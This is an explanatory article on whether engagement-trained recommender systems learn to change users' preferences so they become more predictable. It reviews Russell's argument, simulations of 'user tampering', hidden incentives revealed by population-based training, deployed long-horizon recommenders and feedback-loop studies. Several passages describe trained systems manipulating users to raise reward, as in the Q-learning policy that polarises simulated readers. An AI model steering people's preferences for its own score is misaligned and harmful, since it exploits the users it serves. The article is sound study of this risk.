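# AI systems that make users' preferences more predictable, and the rules and designs meant to prevent it

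## The claim that algorithms change people to predict them

A recommender is a system that chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees on a site or app. Companies mostly score their recommenders on whether people click, how long they watch and whether they come back. A recommender can raise its score by finding out what people like and showing them more of it. In principle, it can also do so by changing what people like, so that their next choice is easier to predict, satisfy or exploit. This is a shortcut because the score rises without the service getting better. Concern about it has spread from video and news feeds to habit-forming apps and to chatbots that learn from users' approval. It is disputed whether systems in use today already take this shortcut.

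The best-known statement of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes the passage at length. Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows her, does better by altering people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them things they already like to click on. A site can then send the more predictable user items she is likely to click on, and so earn more. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and that it is hard to imagine which articles a die-hard centrist would reliably open. The passage, as quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021),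 goes on to list a resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

That is a lot to hang on one mechanism, and it helps to take the argument apart:

1. **The score.** A company trains a recommender to maximise clicks or some similar measure.
2. **The influence.** What the recommender shows people alters what they will choose later.
3. **The learning.** Training picks up on that influence and favours ways of choosing items that leave people more predictable, because predictable people click more.
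4. **The harm.** The people who are easiest to predict hold extreme views, so users drift towards the extremes and politics suffers.

A feed might shift people's tastes even if its training made no use of the shift. In the replies to zdgroff's post, a commenter called reallyeli offers the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and some of them become more extreme as a result. This explanation includes the score, the influence and the harm, but doesn't require training to make use of the shift. To tell it apart from the explanation based on predictability, reallyeli suggests asking whether training would still produce a feed full of extreme content if that content did not make anyone more predictable. If it would, predictability is not the explanation.

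Russell has stated the third step more cautiously since the book. In his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a United States Senate subcommittee, he bases it on theoretical analysis and simulations, and says that the secrecy of social media companies rules out large-scale experiments. He appeals to common sense for the link between extremity and predictability. For the simulations he cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote. The paper says that nobody had yet measured how much of this influence occurs in practice.

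### What a recommender learns from

A recommender has a record of what each person saw and did in response, but no access to what that person wants. Russell told Pomeroy in *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast, that to the algorithm each person is "simply a click history". Engineers train a model on these records by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its forecasts match what the people in the record did next. The model then forecasts how a given person will react to each candidate item, and the recommender puts the items with the best forecasts at the top of the feed.

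For example, the social network X, formerly Twitter, published code in January 2026 that scores posts. According to X, a model predicts the probability of each kind of reaction to a post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts fifteen kinds of reaction, including likes, replies, time spent on the post, blocks, mutes and reports. Measured use of this sort, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, is usually called engagement.

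In computer science, a policy is the rule that chooses the next item to show a person from their record so far. A short-sighted policy maximises only the immediate reward, such as the chance of a click on the next video. A long-horizon policy maximises total reward over many interactions, so it may give up a click tonight to get several next week. Engineers usually train long-horizon policies by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earned more reward. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as typically "greedy one-step models", and the move to reinforcement learning as costly and risky for companies, though interest in it is growing. YouTube names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals. The time horizon matters for step three because changing someone's tastes takes many interactions and brings more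 reward only afterwards. Russell was describing a long-horizon policy when he told Pomeroy that the policy maximises the long-term rate of clicking.

All of this depends on an assumption about what a click means. A preference is what a person would choose from a given set of options. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the two standard ways to identify one. Observers can infer a revealed preference from a person's choices, or the person can give a stated preference when asked. Both can mislead, because people misreport what they want, the wording of a question affects their answers, and their choices depend on the options available.

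Industry leans towards the revealed kind. According to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, companies largely gave up systems built on users' ratings because these were worse at predicting behaviour. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) still finds most recommenders relying almost exclusively on clicks, views, purchases and the like. There are exceptions, or partial ones. YouTube lists survey responses, likes and dislikes among its signals, next to clicks and watch time. (A like is an odd case, an observed click that is also close to a stated opinion.)

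None of these measures assesses whether a change in the user is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on standard engagement metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

### Four reasons why one viewer might click more

Take a viewer, Ruth, who watches cooking videos on her phone in the evening. Over three months her clicks go up by half.

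Perhaps the recommender has only learned Ruth's tastes. It showed her barbecue, cakes and bread, and she kept opening the bread, so now it shows her bread. In that case, Ruth hasn't changed, and the feed suits her better.

The algorithm may instead have shown Ruth something she didn't know about. She had never heard of fermenting vegetables at home until a video on kimchi turned up, and she has watched a dozen such videos since. Her behaviour changed because she had new information. If someone had described kimchi to her three months earlier, she would have wanted to see the video then. zdgroff makes the same point about introducing a viewer to a new YouTube channel. The viewer becomes more likely to click on the follow-up videos, but this "is not the same as changing preferences".

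A preference shift is a change in what a person would choose when the options and the information stay the same. Suppose the feed has been sending Ruth videos of chefs insulting one another. At first she skipped most of them. Now, when she sees the same screen of videos as in the first week and knows no more about any of them, she picks the chefs' quarrel instead of a recipe video.

The remaining possibility is that Ruth had a weakness all along and the system learned to exploit it. She is tired at eleven at night and bad at stopping, so videos that break off before the dish comes out of the oven keep her up until one. If someone asked her, she would say she would rather be asleep, just as she would have said in the spring. There was already a gap between what she does and what she wants, and the system did not need to change either.

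The hardest distinction to maintain is between learning information and changing preferences. If Ruth watches a series on how factories make bread and loses her appetite for bread, it is unclear whether she has learned a fact or acquired a preference. Ozzie Gooen, replying to zdgroff, calls the line thin and asks which side a public divided over abortion would fall on. Ashton and Franklin concede that researchers often use "preferences" to cover beliefs as well. The same difficulty affects an experiment zdgroff proposes, which would expose one group of people to a recommender and another group to none, then put both in the same environment and check whether the first group has become more predictable. This holds the options fixed, but zdgroff admits that it does not account for what the first group has learned in the meantime.

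All four cases look alike in the click record. Ashton and Franklin argue that once a system retrains on behaviour it helped to produce, it becomes difficult to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put part of this into one line of algebra. Let φ be the model that a company runs now and θ a model that it might run next. Write D(φ) for the pattern of behaviour that people show under the current model, D(θ) for the pattern they would show under the new one, and Risk for a model's average error on a given pattern. The error that the company will see after the switch is then

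Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

This holds trivially, since two of the terms on the right cancel, but it shows two ways the error can fall. The company can shrink the first term by fitting people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also make the bracket negative by moving people towards behaviour that the new model forecasts better, which they call steering. Steering includes more than changing tastes. Telling Ruth about kimchi also changes her behaviour, as does putting a video at the top of her screen because the model forecasts that she will watch it, which helps make the forecast come true.

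How much a company can gain by steering people depends on how far it can change their behaviour. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that any action open to the firm would cause, and proves that this quantity limits how much steering can add to learning. Step two of Russell's argument therefore limits step three, because if nothing a platform shows has much effect on what people do, training has almost no effect to pick up on.

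### Predictable, easy to satisfy, easy to exploit

Russell's argument moves quickly from "more predictable" to "more clicks", but a user can become more predictable without clicking more. Suppose that Ruth clicks on an item with probability *p*. A forecaster who knows only *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when she always clicks or never does. If she never clicks, her behavior is perfectly predictable, but she earns the system nothing.

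A recommender gets more clicks from a more predictable user when there is something she reliably clicks on. Suppose that each evening Ruth is equally likely to be in the mood for baking or politics, and the recommender can show her one video. She clicks on a video that matches her mood 80 per cent of the time and never clicks on the other kind. If the recommender can't tell her mood, it averages 0.4 clicks an evening. If Ruth permanently settles on politics, it averages 0.8, although she likes political videos no more than she did before. This is a simple example of Russell's mechanism. But the recommender could also average 0.8 through ordinary learning, by inferring her mood from the time she logs on, without changing her preferences.

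A system scored on accuracy itself would be different, because it would gain from anything that makes the outcome more certain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which concerns forecasts that affect what they forecast, gives the extreme case and treats it as the worst outcome: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." A recommender scored on clicks would gain nothing from a user's death, because it needs living users to click.

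Carroll and colleagues instead base their argument on preferences that are easier to satisfy. They give two reasons why some preferences might be easier to satisfy than others. More content exists for some tastes, and a strong taste for one type of content can lead to more engagement than a weak one. Their model illustrates the second reason. It represents a person's tastes and an item as two lists of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds the products to get the item's value to that person. If all of Ruth's tastes doubled in strength, every video that suited her would be worth twice as much to her. Someone who is easy to satisfy may still be hard to predict. If Ruth would happily watch any of the ten videos on her screen, she will click on one every night, but nobody can predict which one.

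A user is easy to exploit if a system can get her to behave in ways she would reject on reflection. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute models a user as an impulsive self, who chooses now, and a reflective self, who regrets it later. In that model, the harm from maximising engagement depends on whether the content works like junk food. Hardt and colleagues describe how a video platform could reward creators for consistency, so that their audiences become more predictable, or recommend addictive content that exploits viewers' weaknesses. A viewer still watching at one in the morning may be dissatisfied, but clicks and minutes watched cannot distinguish her from a delighted one. This is one reason to ask people directly, and YouTube says that its surveys help it to understand satisfaction, "not just watch time".

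### Accident and design

This can happen without any designer intending it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many recommenders assume that tastes never change. When such a system does shift users' tastes, the shift is a side effect that its own model of the user leaves out. Training can also exploit this influence without any concept of manipulation, because it keeps whichever version of the model scored best, and that version is deployed even if it scored best partly because it changed people. In his *Written Statement* for a Senate forum, Russell (2023) compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, because the machine pursues the objective that people gave it and that objective is wrong.

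Some designers do intend to create habit or dependence, and others want to change opinions or increase sales. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) names money, politics and ego as motives for using a recommender to do this. Russell told Pomeroy that he regards the platforms' part in polarisation as a by-product, but also that the click-bait and disinformation industries had hijacked the algorithms for their own purposes. A company may also know that its recommender is influencing people in ways it didn't intend, and leave it as it is. Russell attributes this to the strong pressure not to change an algorithm that brings in a lot of revenue.

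## How a reward for engagement becomes a reward for changing users

In the third step of Russell's argument, training comes to favour changing people. Rewarding a system for total clicks over many sessions can be enough to cause this, because what a person sees in one session affects what she clicks on in the next.

### The loop between feed and user

Carroll and colleagues model this as a cycle that repeats every session. At session t the user is in a state zₜ, which covers everything about her that affects what she will do, including her preferences. The policy uses her record to pick an item sₜ (in their version, a list of items). She then makes a choice, such as clicking or scrolling past, and r(zₜ, sₜ) is the recommender's expected reward from that choice. After seeing the item, she is in a new state zₜ₊₁, and the next session starts from there.

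A long-horizon policy maximises the expected sum of these rewards:

J = E[r(z₀, s₀) + γ r(z₁, s₁) + γ² r(z₂, s₂) + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later clicks count. In the short-sighted case, γ = 0, only tonight's click counts. At γ = 0.999, a click a hundred sessions away counts about nine tenths as much as a click tonight.

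The user's state appears in every term, and after the first term it is partly the recommender's own doing. To see what that is worth, split the sum into tonight and everything afterwards. Let V(z) be the most reward that any policy can expect from a user who starts in state z. Showing her item s is then worth

Q(z, s) = r(z, s) + γ V(z′)

where z′ is the state that the item leaves her in. Suppose she is more likely to click on item A tonight than on item B. A long-horizon policy still earns more by showing her B whenever

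γ [V(z_B) − V(z_A)] > r(z, A) − r(z, B)

The right-hand side is the reward the recommender gives up tonight. The left-hand side is what it gains later from having a user in the state B produces instead of the one A produces. For a short-sighted policy, the left-hand side is zero, so the policy always shows A. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* compares this kind of value to a power pellet in Pac-Man, which is worth few points but lets the player eat the ghosts.

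The inequality takes no account of why the later reward is higher, so telling Ruth about kimchi counts the same as changing her tastes.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Each evening Ruth wants a baking video with probability 0.60 and a political video with probability 0.40. The recommender shows her one video, and she clicks if it matches what she wants. Seeing baking raises her interest in baking to 0.65 and no further. Each political video raises her interest in politics by 0.05, up to a ceiling of 0.95.

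A recommender that always shows baking gets an expected 0.60 clicks on the first evening and 0.65 on every evening after that. For one that always shows politics, expected clicks start at 0.40 and rise by 0.05 each evening until they reach 0.95 on the twelfth.

| | Always baking | Always politics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks over 10 evenings | 6.45 | 6.25 |
| Expected clicks over 100 evenings | 64.95 | 91.70 |
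| Uncertainty of her choice at the end (0.97 bits at the start) | 0.93 bits | 0.29 bits |

The last row measures how hard it is to forecast what Ruth will want. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. Always showing politics therefore makes her more likely to click and much more predictable, but politics doesn't overtake baking until the eleventh evening. If the evenings go on forever and each evening's clicks are discounted by a factor of γ relative to the evening before, politics does better when γ is above about 0.86. A short-sighted policy never chooses politics, because baking has the better chance of a click each evening.

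I have rigged nothing in the score, but the user is another matter.

In this example, Ruth's interest in politics can grow far stronger than her interest in baking. If her interest in baking could also rise by 0.05 each time, up to 0.95, always showing baking would earn 93.60 clicks over 100 evenings, and a policy that considers only the next click would still move her there. How far ahead the system looks matters when a change that earns more clicks overall loses clicks at first. As ordinary forecasting improves, the system gains less by changing her.

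### Simulated voters and "user tampering"

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first set out how a recommender could increase its reward by changing a user. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics next. A model of the situation therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's interests.

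Recommendations can affect that variable. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's later interests, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender can raise its expected reward through this path. A trained policy "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. User tampering changes the user's interests, while the reward function stays the same and still counts clicks correctly.

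This definition of exploiting is broad. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so giving someone new information can count. A policy that accidentally changed a user's tastes and then adapted to the new ones could also count, because in the comparison world there would have been no change to adapt to.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has three news sources (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and five users, each defined by their probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two sources. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, earns one point per click, and has a discount factor of 0.999. The simulation also includes a polarisation effect. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article,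 her chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, and the reverse happens to right-wing users. Centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which seeing opposing views on social media often made people more polarised, but they call their version greatly simplified.

The recommender was trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the total reward each action leads to in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to the users, who had by then become more left-wing.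 It did the reverse with right-wing users, and mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user. The pattern also appeared with users not included in training.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. It received about as much reward as the manipulative policy. They take this as a further reason for concern, since training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But it also means that manipulation added little to the reward in this environment, and that a company in the same position could give it up and lose almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because random recommendations polarise some users too.

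### When short-sighted training looks ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how training only short-sighted policies can fail to prevent the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes. Such a change is not always bad, since a working collision alarm reduces the number of collisions in its data.

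They distinguish an incentive that exists from one that training responds to. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would. A system "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In Ruth's case, the incentive to show politics is present under any training method, but a short-sighted method should keep it hidden.

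Krueger and colleagues suspected that an outer loop could reveal it. An outer loop is a procedure that supervises the training of one or more models and adjusts them based on their results. Their main example, population-based training, runs many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. Each copy may learn only from its current score, but its score at the end of an interval also depends on how it affected its surroundings earlier.

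They built two small tests in which a system that behaves as intended should ignore the future:

- **Forecasting.** The system forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The system can thus accept a worse forecast now in return for an easier task later.
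- **Cooperation.** The system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but costs a full point in the next. A short-sighted learner should always defect.

The ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, especially when the intervals between comparisons were shorter. Some failures occurred even when the procedure compared the copies after every round, so looking further ahead cannot fully explain them.

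Krueger and colleagues also found that setting the discount factor, γ, to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. After a specially arranged start, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most rounds in which it cooperated followed other rounds of cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. The algorithm therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

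Their third experiment simulates a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a user will select, and its accuracy is the score. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article at the top of the feed always increases a user's interest in that type of article. They also assumed that users return more often when the top article interests them. In symbols, if a user of type x sees article type ŷ at the top, then

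loyalty of x → loyalty of x + 0.03 × (interest of x in ŷ)

interest of x in ŷ → interest of x in ŷ + 0.003

after which the model rescales her interests so that their overall strength stays the same.

Across 20 runs, population-based training made the forecasts accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among systems of equal accuracy, population-based training increased these shifts only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and reduced them when it was lower.

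Krueger and colleagues describe this environment as extremely crude, and some drift is built into it, so the experiment can only show that the outer loop adds to that drift. The collapse to one type of user also suggests that a system can become more accurate without changing anyone. If the people who are hard to predict leave, those who remain are easier to predict on average.

### What the simulations take for granted

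The two simulated news feeds rest on nearly opposite assumptions about people. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing a topic makes a user like it more, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing the other side's articles makes a user prefer her own side. Both effects create an incentive to change users, but they lead to different feeds. The first shows the user more and more of the same, and the second shows a left-wing user a run of right-wing articles before going back to left-wing ones. No single pattern in a company's logs would therefore reveal this kind of manipulation.

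Changing a user's interests increases a recommender's total clicks only if those interests change enough, and quickly enough, to make up for the clicks lost in the meantime. In the invented example, suppose that each political video raised Ruth's interest in politics by half a percentage point instead of five. Always showing politics would then get 64.75 clicks over 100 evenings, slightly fewer than the 64.95 from always showing baking. The recommender would have no incentive to change Ruth's interests over that period, even though it could still change them.

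Training must also be able to detect the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could practise repeatedly on the same five users, with their original preferences restored each time. A real platform cannot reset its users' preferences, although having millions of similar users partly makes up for this. If it has always shown Ruth baking, it has no record of how eleven evenings of politics would affect her. Occasional random recommendations help, but the system must then estimate the effect of a long sequence from short parts of many people's histories.

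Those histories have gaps. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that learns from successive encounters between a viewer and a creator. The company stores only a limited stretch of each viewer's history, so the engineers could reconstruct just 47 per cent of the consecutive pairs of encounters they needed. They trained another model to estimate the missing next states. The recommender therefore learns partly from an estimate of what happens to viewers, and it cannot learn about any influence that the estimate leaves out.

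The signal can also be weak. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had barely been using Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images. They tried to use one day's behaviour to predict who would become a regular user over the following two weeks. About 4 per cent did. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model ranked the pair correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That was accurate enough for choosing which behaviours to reward, but far from showing clearly how any one recommendation affects a person.

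### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited notable work by YouTube and Meta on training recommenders with reinforcement learning. Live tests published in 2025 and 2026 by Pinterest, Kuaishou and two unnamed video platforms used a mix of short and long horizons.

Until recently, some large systems still optimized only for users' immediate responses. *MTRec* (2025) reports a test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, where the existing model learned only from whether people clicked. *RecoMind* replaced a policy of this kind with reinforcement learning, but it optimizes only within a single session. It can therefore learn what keeps someone watching that night, but it isn't rewarded for changes in taste that take weeks.

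Pinterest looks further ahead, mostly without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trained a ranking model on whether people came back within a day or a week to images they had saved. Wang and colleagues define nearly the same sum as J, with a reward each time the user returns, but they don't maximise it directly because returns are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Reinforcement learning would also need a lot of data and separate rewards for different parts of the site. They instead train models to forecast saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, and add those forecasts to an item's ranking score.

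This brings back part of the incentive, since an item now scores higher if more engagement tends to follow it. But forecasting what follows an item is different from measuring what it causes. Someone who opens a recipe and then browses all evening might have done so without the recipe. Wang and colleagues describe the link they found between deeper engagement, longer sessions and quicker returns as observational.

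Kuaishou's system comes closest to the long-horizon policy in the theory. Li and colleagues reward a sequence of encounters between a viewer and a creator, however far apart the encounters are. Their stated aim is to strengthen the pair's "mutual stickiness". In live streaming, the rewarded steps are a click, then a follow, then a virtual gift.

| System | What the training rewards | Live test | Reported change |
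|---|---|---|---|
| *RecoMind* | Engagement within one session | 40 million users | Videos watched +8.85%; watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Returns to saved images within one or seven days | About 12 million users per group, two months | Clicks on revisited images +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Wang and colleagues, home feed | Downloads and screenshots later in the session | 1.5% of traffic, three to four weeks | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%; time in app +0.10% |
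| Li and colleagues, live streams | Follows and gifts over repeated encounters | Over 20 million users, July to October 2024 | Revenue +38.64% (95% interval 13.43% to 60.31%) |
| Li and colleagues, short videos | Watch time over repeated encounters | 20% of users, November to December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |

Li and colleagues also tested their short-video method on simulated users modelled on Kuaishou's data, where it produced more than six times as much watch time per session as an ordinary ranking model. With real users, the gain was about an eighth of one per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems it was compared with may not have been equally strong, but such a large gap suggests that simulated users may be far easier to influence than real ones.

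Small average gains could still include large changes in a few people, and the rise in live-streaming revenue was not small. Viewers may have sent more gifts because they grew attached to particular streamers, or because the system showed them streamers they would have liked all along.

The Pinterest work also complicates Russell's prediction about how users will change. Wang and colleagues found that people who engaged deeply with several kinds of content were more likely to become regular users, while those who skimmed many categories were less likely to, after accounting for how much they had seen. They therefore gave extra weight in training to engagement with images outside a person's established interests. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged in two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18 per cent. Pinterest expected to gain from broadening people's interests, which would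 tend to make them harder to predict.

Even when a company's models optimise only for the short term, its testing can act as an outer loop. Pinterest tunes the weights on its forecasts outside the ranking model, looking for settings that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. When it first penalised images that people opened and left within a second, the overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period, users who visited less often became less engaged and less likely to return. The engineers changed the penalty and tested again for a month. Choosing between versions this way rewards whatever brings people back, including any change in their preferences that has that effect. This selection is much weaker than the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues simulated, because it adjusts a few weights over weeks rather than copying whole models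 at short intervals.

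## What feeds do to users' choices

A recommender can narrow what people watch even if it is designed only to get the next click. Suppose Ruth opens two bread videos in her first week. The system raises its estimate of her interest in bread and shows her more bread videos. This gives her more chances to click on bread, but she can't click on woodworking videos because she is never shown any. Her record soon contains many bread videos and no woodworking videos, so the system's next estimate favors bread even more. If seeing bread videos also makes her like bread more, the estimate becomes more accurate as it becomes more lopsided.

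Training the system on a long horizon would add a direct incentive to shift Ruth's tastes, as Carroll and colleagues argue, but this loop works without that incentive. It changes her tastes, and not just what she watches, only if exposure makes her fonder of bread. Two well-known simulations make opposite assumptions about whether exposure has that effect.

### When clicks feed interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume that tastes move. They write a user's interest in item *a* at step t as a number μₜ(a). At zero she clicks on the item half the time, at 1 she clicks 73 per cent of the time, and at 3 she clicks 95 per cent of the time. Each time the system shows her the item, the number changes by a small amount δ(a):

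μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if she clicks

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) if she doesn't

If *p* is her current chance of clicking, one showing changes her interest by δ(a)(2*p* − 1) on average. When δ is positive, this raises her interest if *p* is above one half and lowers it if *p* is below. With repeated showings, she tends to end up liking a lot what she slightly liked and never opening what she slightly disliked. The process is slow at the paper's step sizes, which are at most 0.01. Ignoring random variation, an item with a step size of 0.01 needs about 275 showings to raise her chance of clicking from 73 to 95 per cent.

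Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if their distance from where they started grows without limit. They prove two versions of this. Interests are weakly degenerate if they eventually pass every bound, whether or not they come back. Even a running tally of heads minus tails in repeated coin tosses meets this condition. Interests are strongly degenerate if they go off to an extreme and stay there. This requires that each change in interests be bounded in size and that, far enough from the middle, the average change point outwards by at least some fixed amount.

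Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders. One chose items at random. Another was given the user's exact current interests and showed her the top five items. Two learned from her clicks while also trying out unfamiliar items. The last was given the rate at which clicks raised each item's appeal and always showed the five items with the highest rates, which also earned the most clicks in the long run. This last recommender changed her interests fastest, followed by the one given her current interests, then the two learners. Random recommendations changed them too, but slowly. With every recommender except the random one, both what the user saw and what she liked best quickly shrank to about five items.

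The recommender that knew her current interests matters most here because it narrowed her tastes without planning ahead. It showed her the items she liked most at the time. A little randomness made the drift worse because it uncovered items with a larger δ, and only a lot of randomness slowed it. The best remedy in the simulation was to combine random exploration with a growing catalogue, so that the system did not have to show any item too often. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, so adding new bread videos does not help if the growing interest is in bread.

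The result depends on the sign of δ. Jiang and colleagues draw it at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click leaves the user slightly *less* interested, and interest in those items drifts back towards zero. They state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but their stronger theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ. The same split appears in a simpler version in the appendix, where interest follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b. Interest diverges when k is positive and settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0, however often the system shows the item. Which case applies depends on how people respond, and the paper has no data on people. Jiang and colleagues list this among its limitations, since nobody observes a user's interests directly.

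### Narrower viewing with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, hold tastes constant. Each of their 100 simulated users gets a fixed value from each item and can judge about 98 per cent of that value in advance. These people know their own minds almost perfectly. They are also a little lazy. A user picks the item with the highest product

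n^(−0.8) × (the value she can see)

where n is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place must look more than six times as valuable as the top item before she will choose it.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. They paired each user with the person the system considered most similar. Some similarity is harmless, because people with the same tastes should end up with many of the same items, so they compared the result with what an ideal recommender, one that knew everybody's true values, would have produced.

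When the system trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. When it retrained at every step on choices that its earlier rankings had influenced, users became more alike than the ideal and kept converging, without getting any more value from what they consumed. Every method except random recommendation had this effect. The effect was worst for the users who got the least value, which suggests that the harm falls on people with unusual tastes.

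Users' preferences stayed fixed in this simulation, but the shared ranking pushed users towards the same items, so each user's choices became easier to predict from her neighbours' choices. In a company's logs, this would look much like the narrowing in Jiang and colleagues' model. They cite an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that the films recommended to users and the films they watched became less varied over time. That finding fits both models, but it also fits the possibility that people settle into their tastes without the influence of recommendations.

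### Why exposure might raise liking

Psychologists have studied how exposure affects preferences for decades. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) describes experiments in which people saw invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen something, the more favourably they rated it, although they had learned nothing about it. This mere exposure effect corresponds to a positive drift in Jiang and colleagues' model that occurs even without a click.

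*A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repetition at first and later falls. That decline would stop the loop from continuing indefinitely, at least for a single item. But feeds repeat kinds of item and rarely the same item, and it's unclear how far results from meaningless characters apply to a year of political commentary.

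Other research suggests that people may adopt preferences that somebody else attributes to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated issues in the news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. The clipboard was rigged so that when participants folded the first page over the back, a slip of paper stuck there and uncovered the same statements with two of them reversed. Their ratings stayed the same, so they now appeared to hold the opposite opinion on those two. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers.

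Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed statements, and 69 per cent left at least one of the two uncorrected. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

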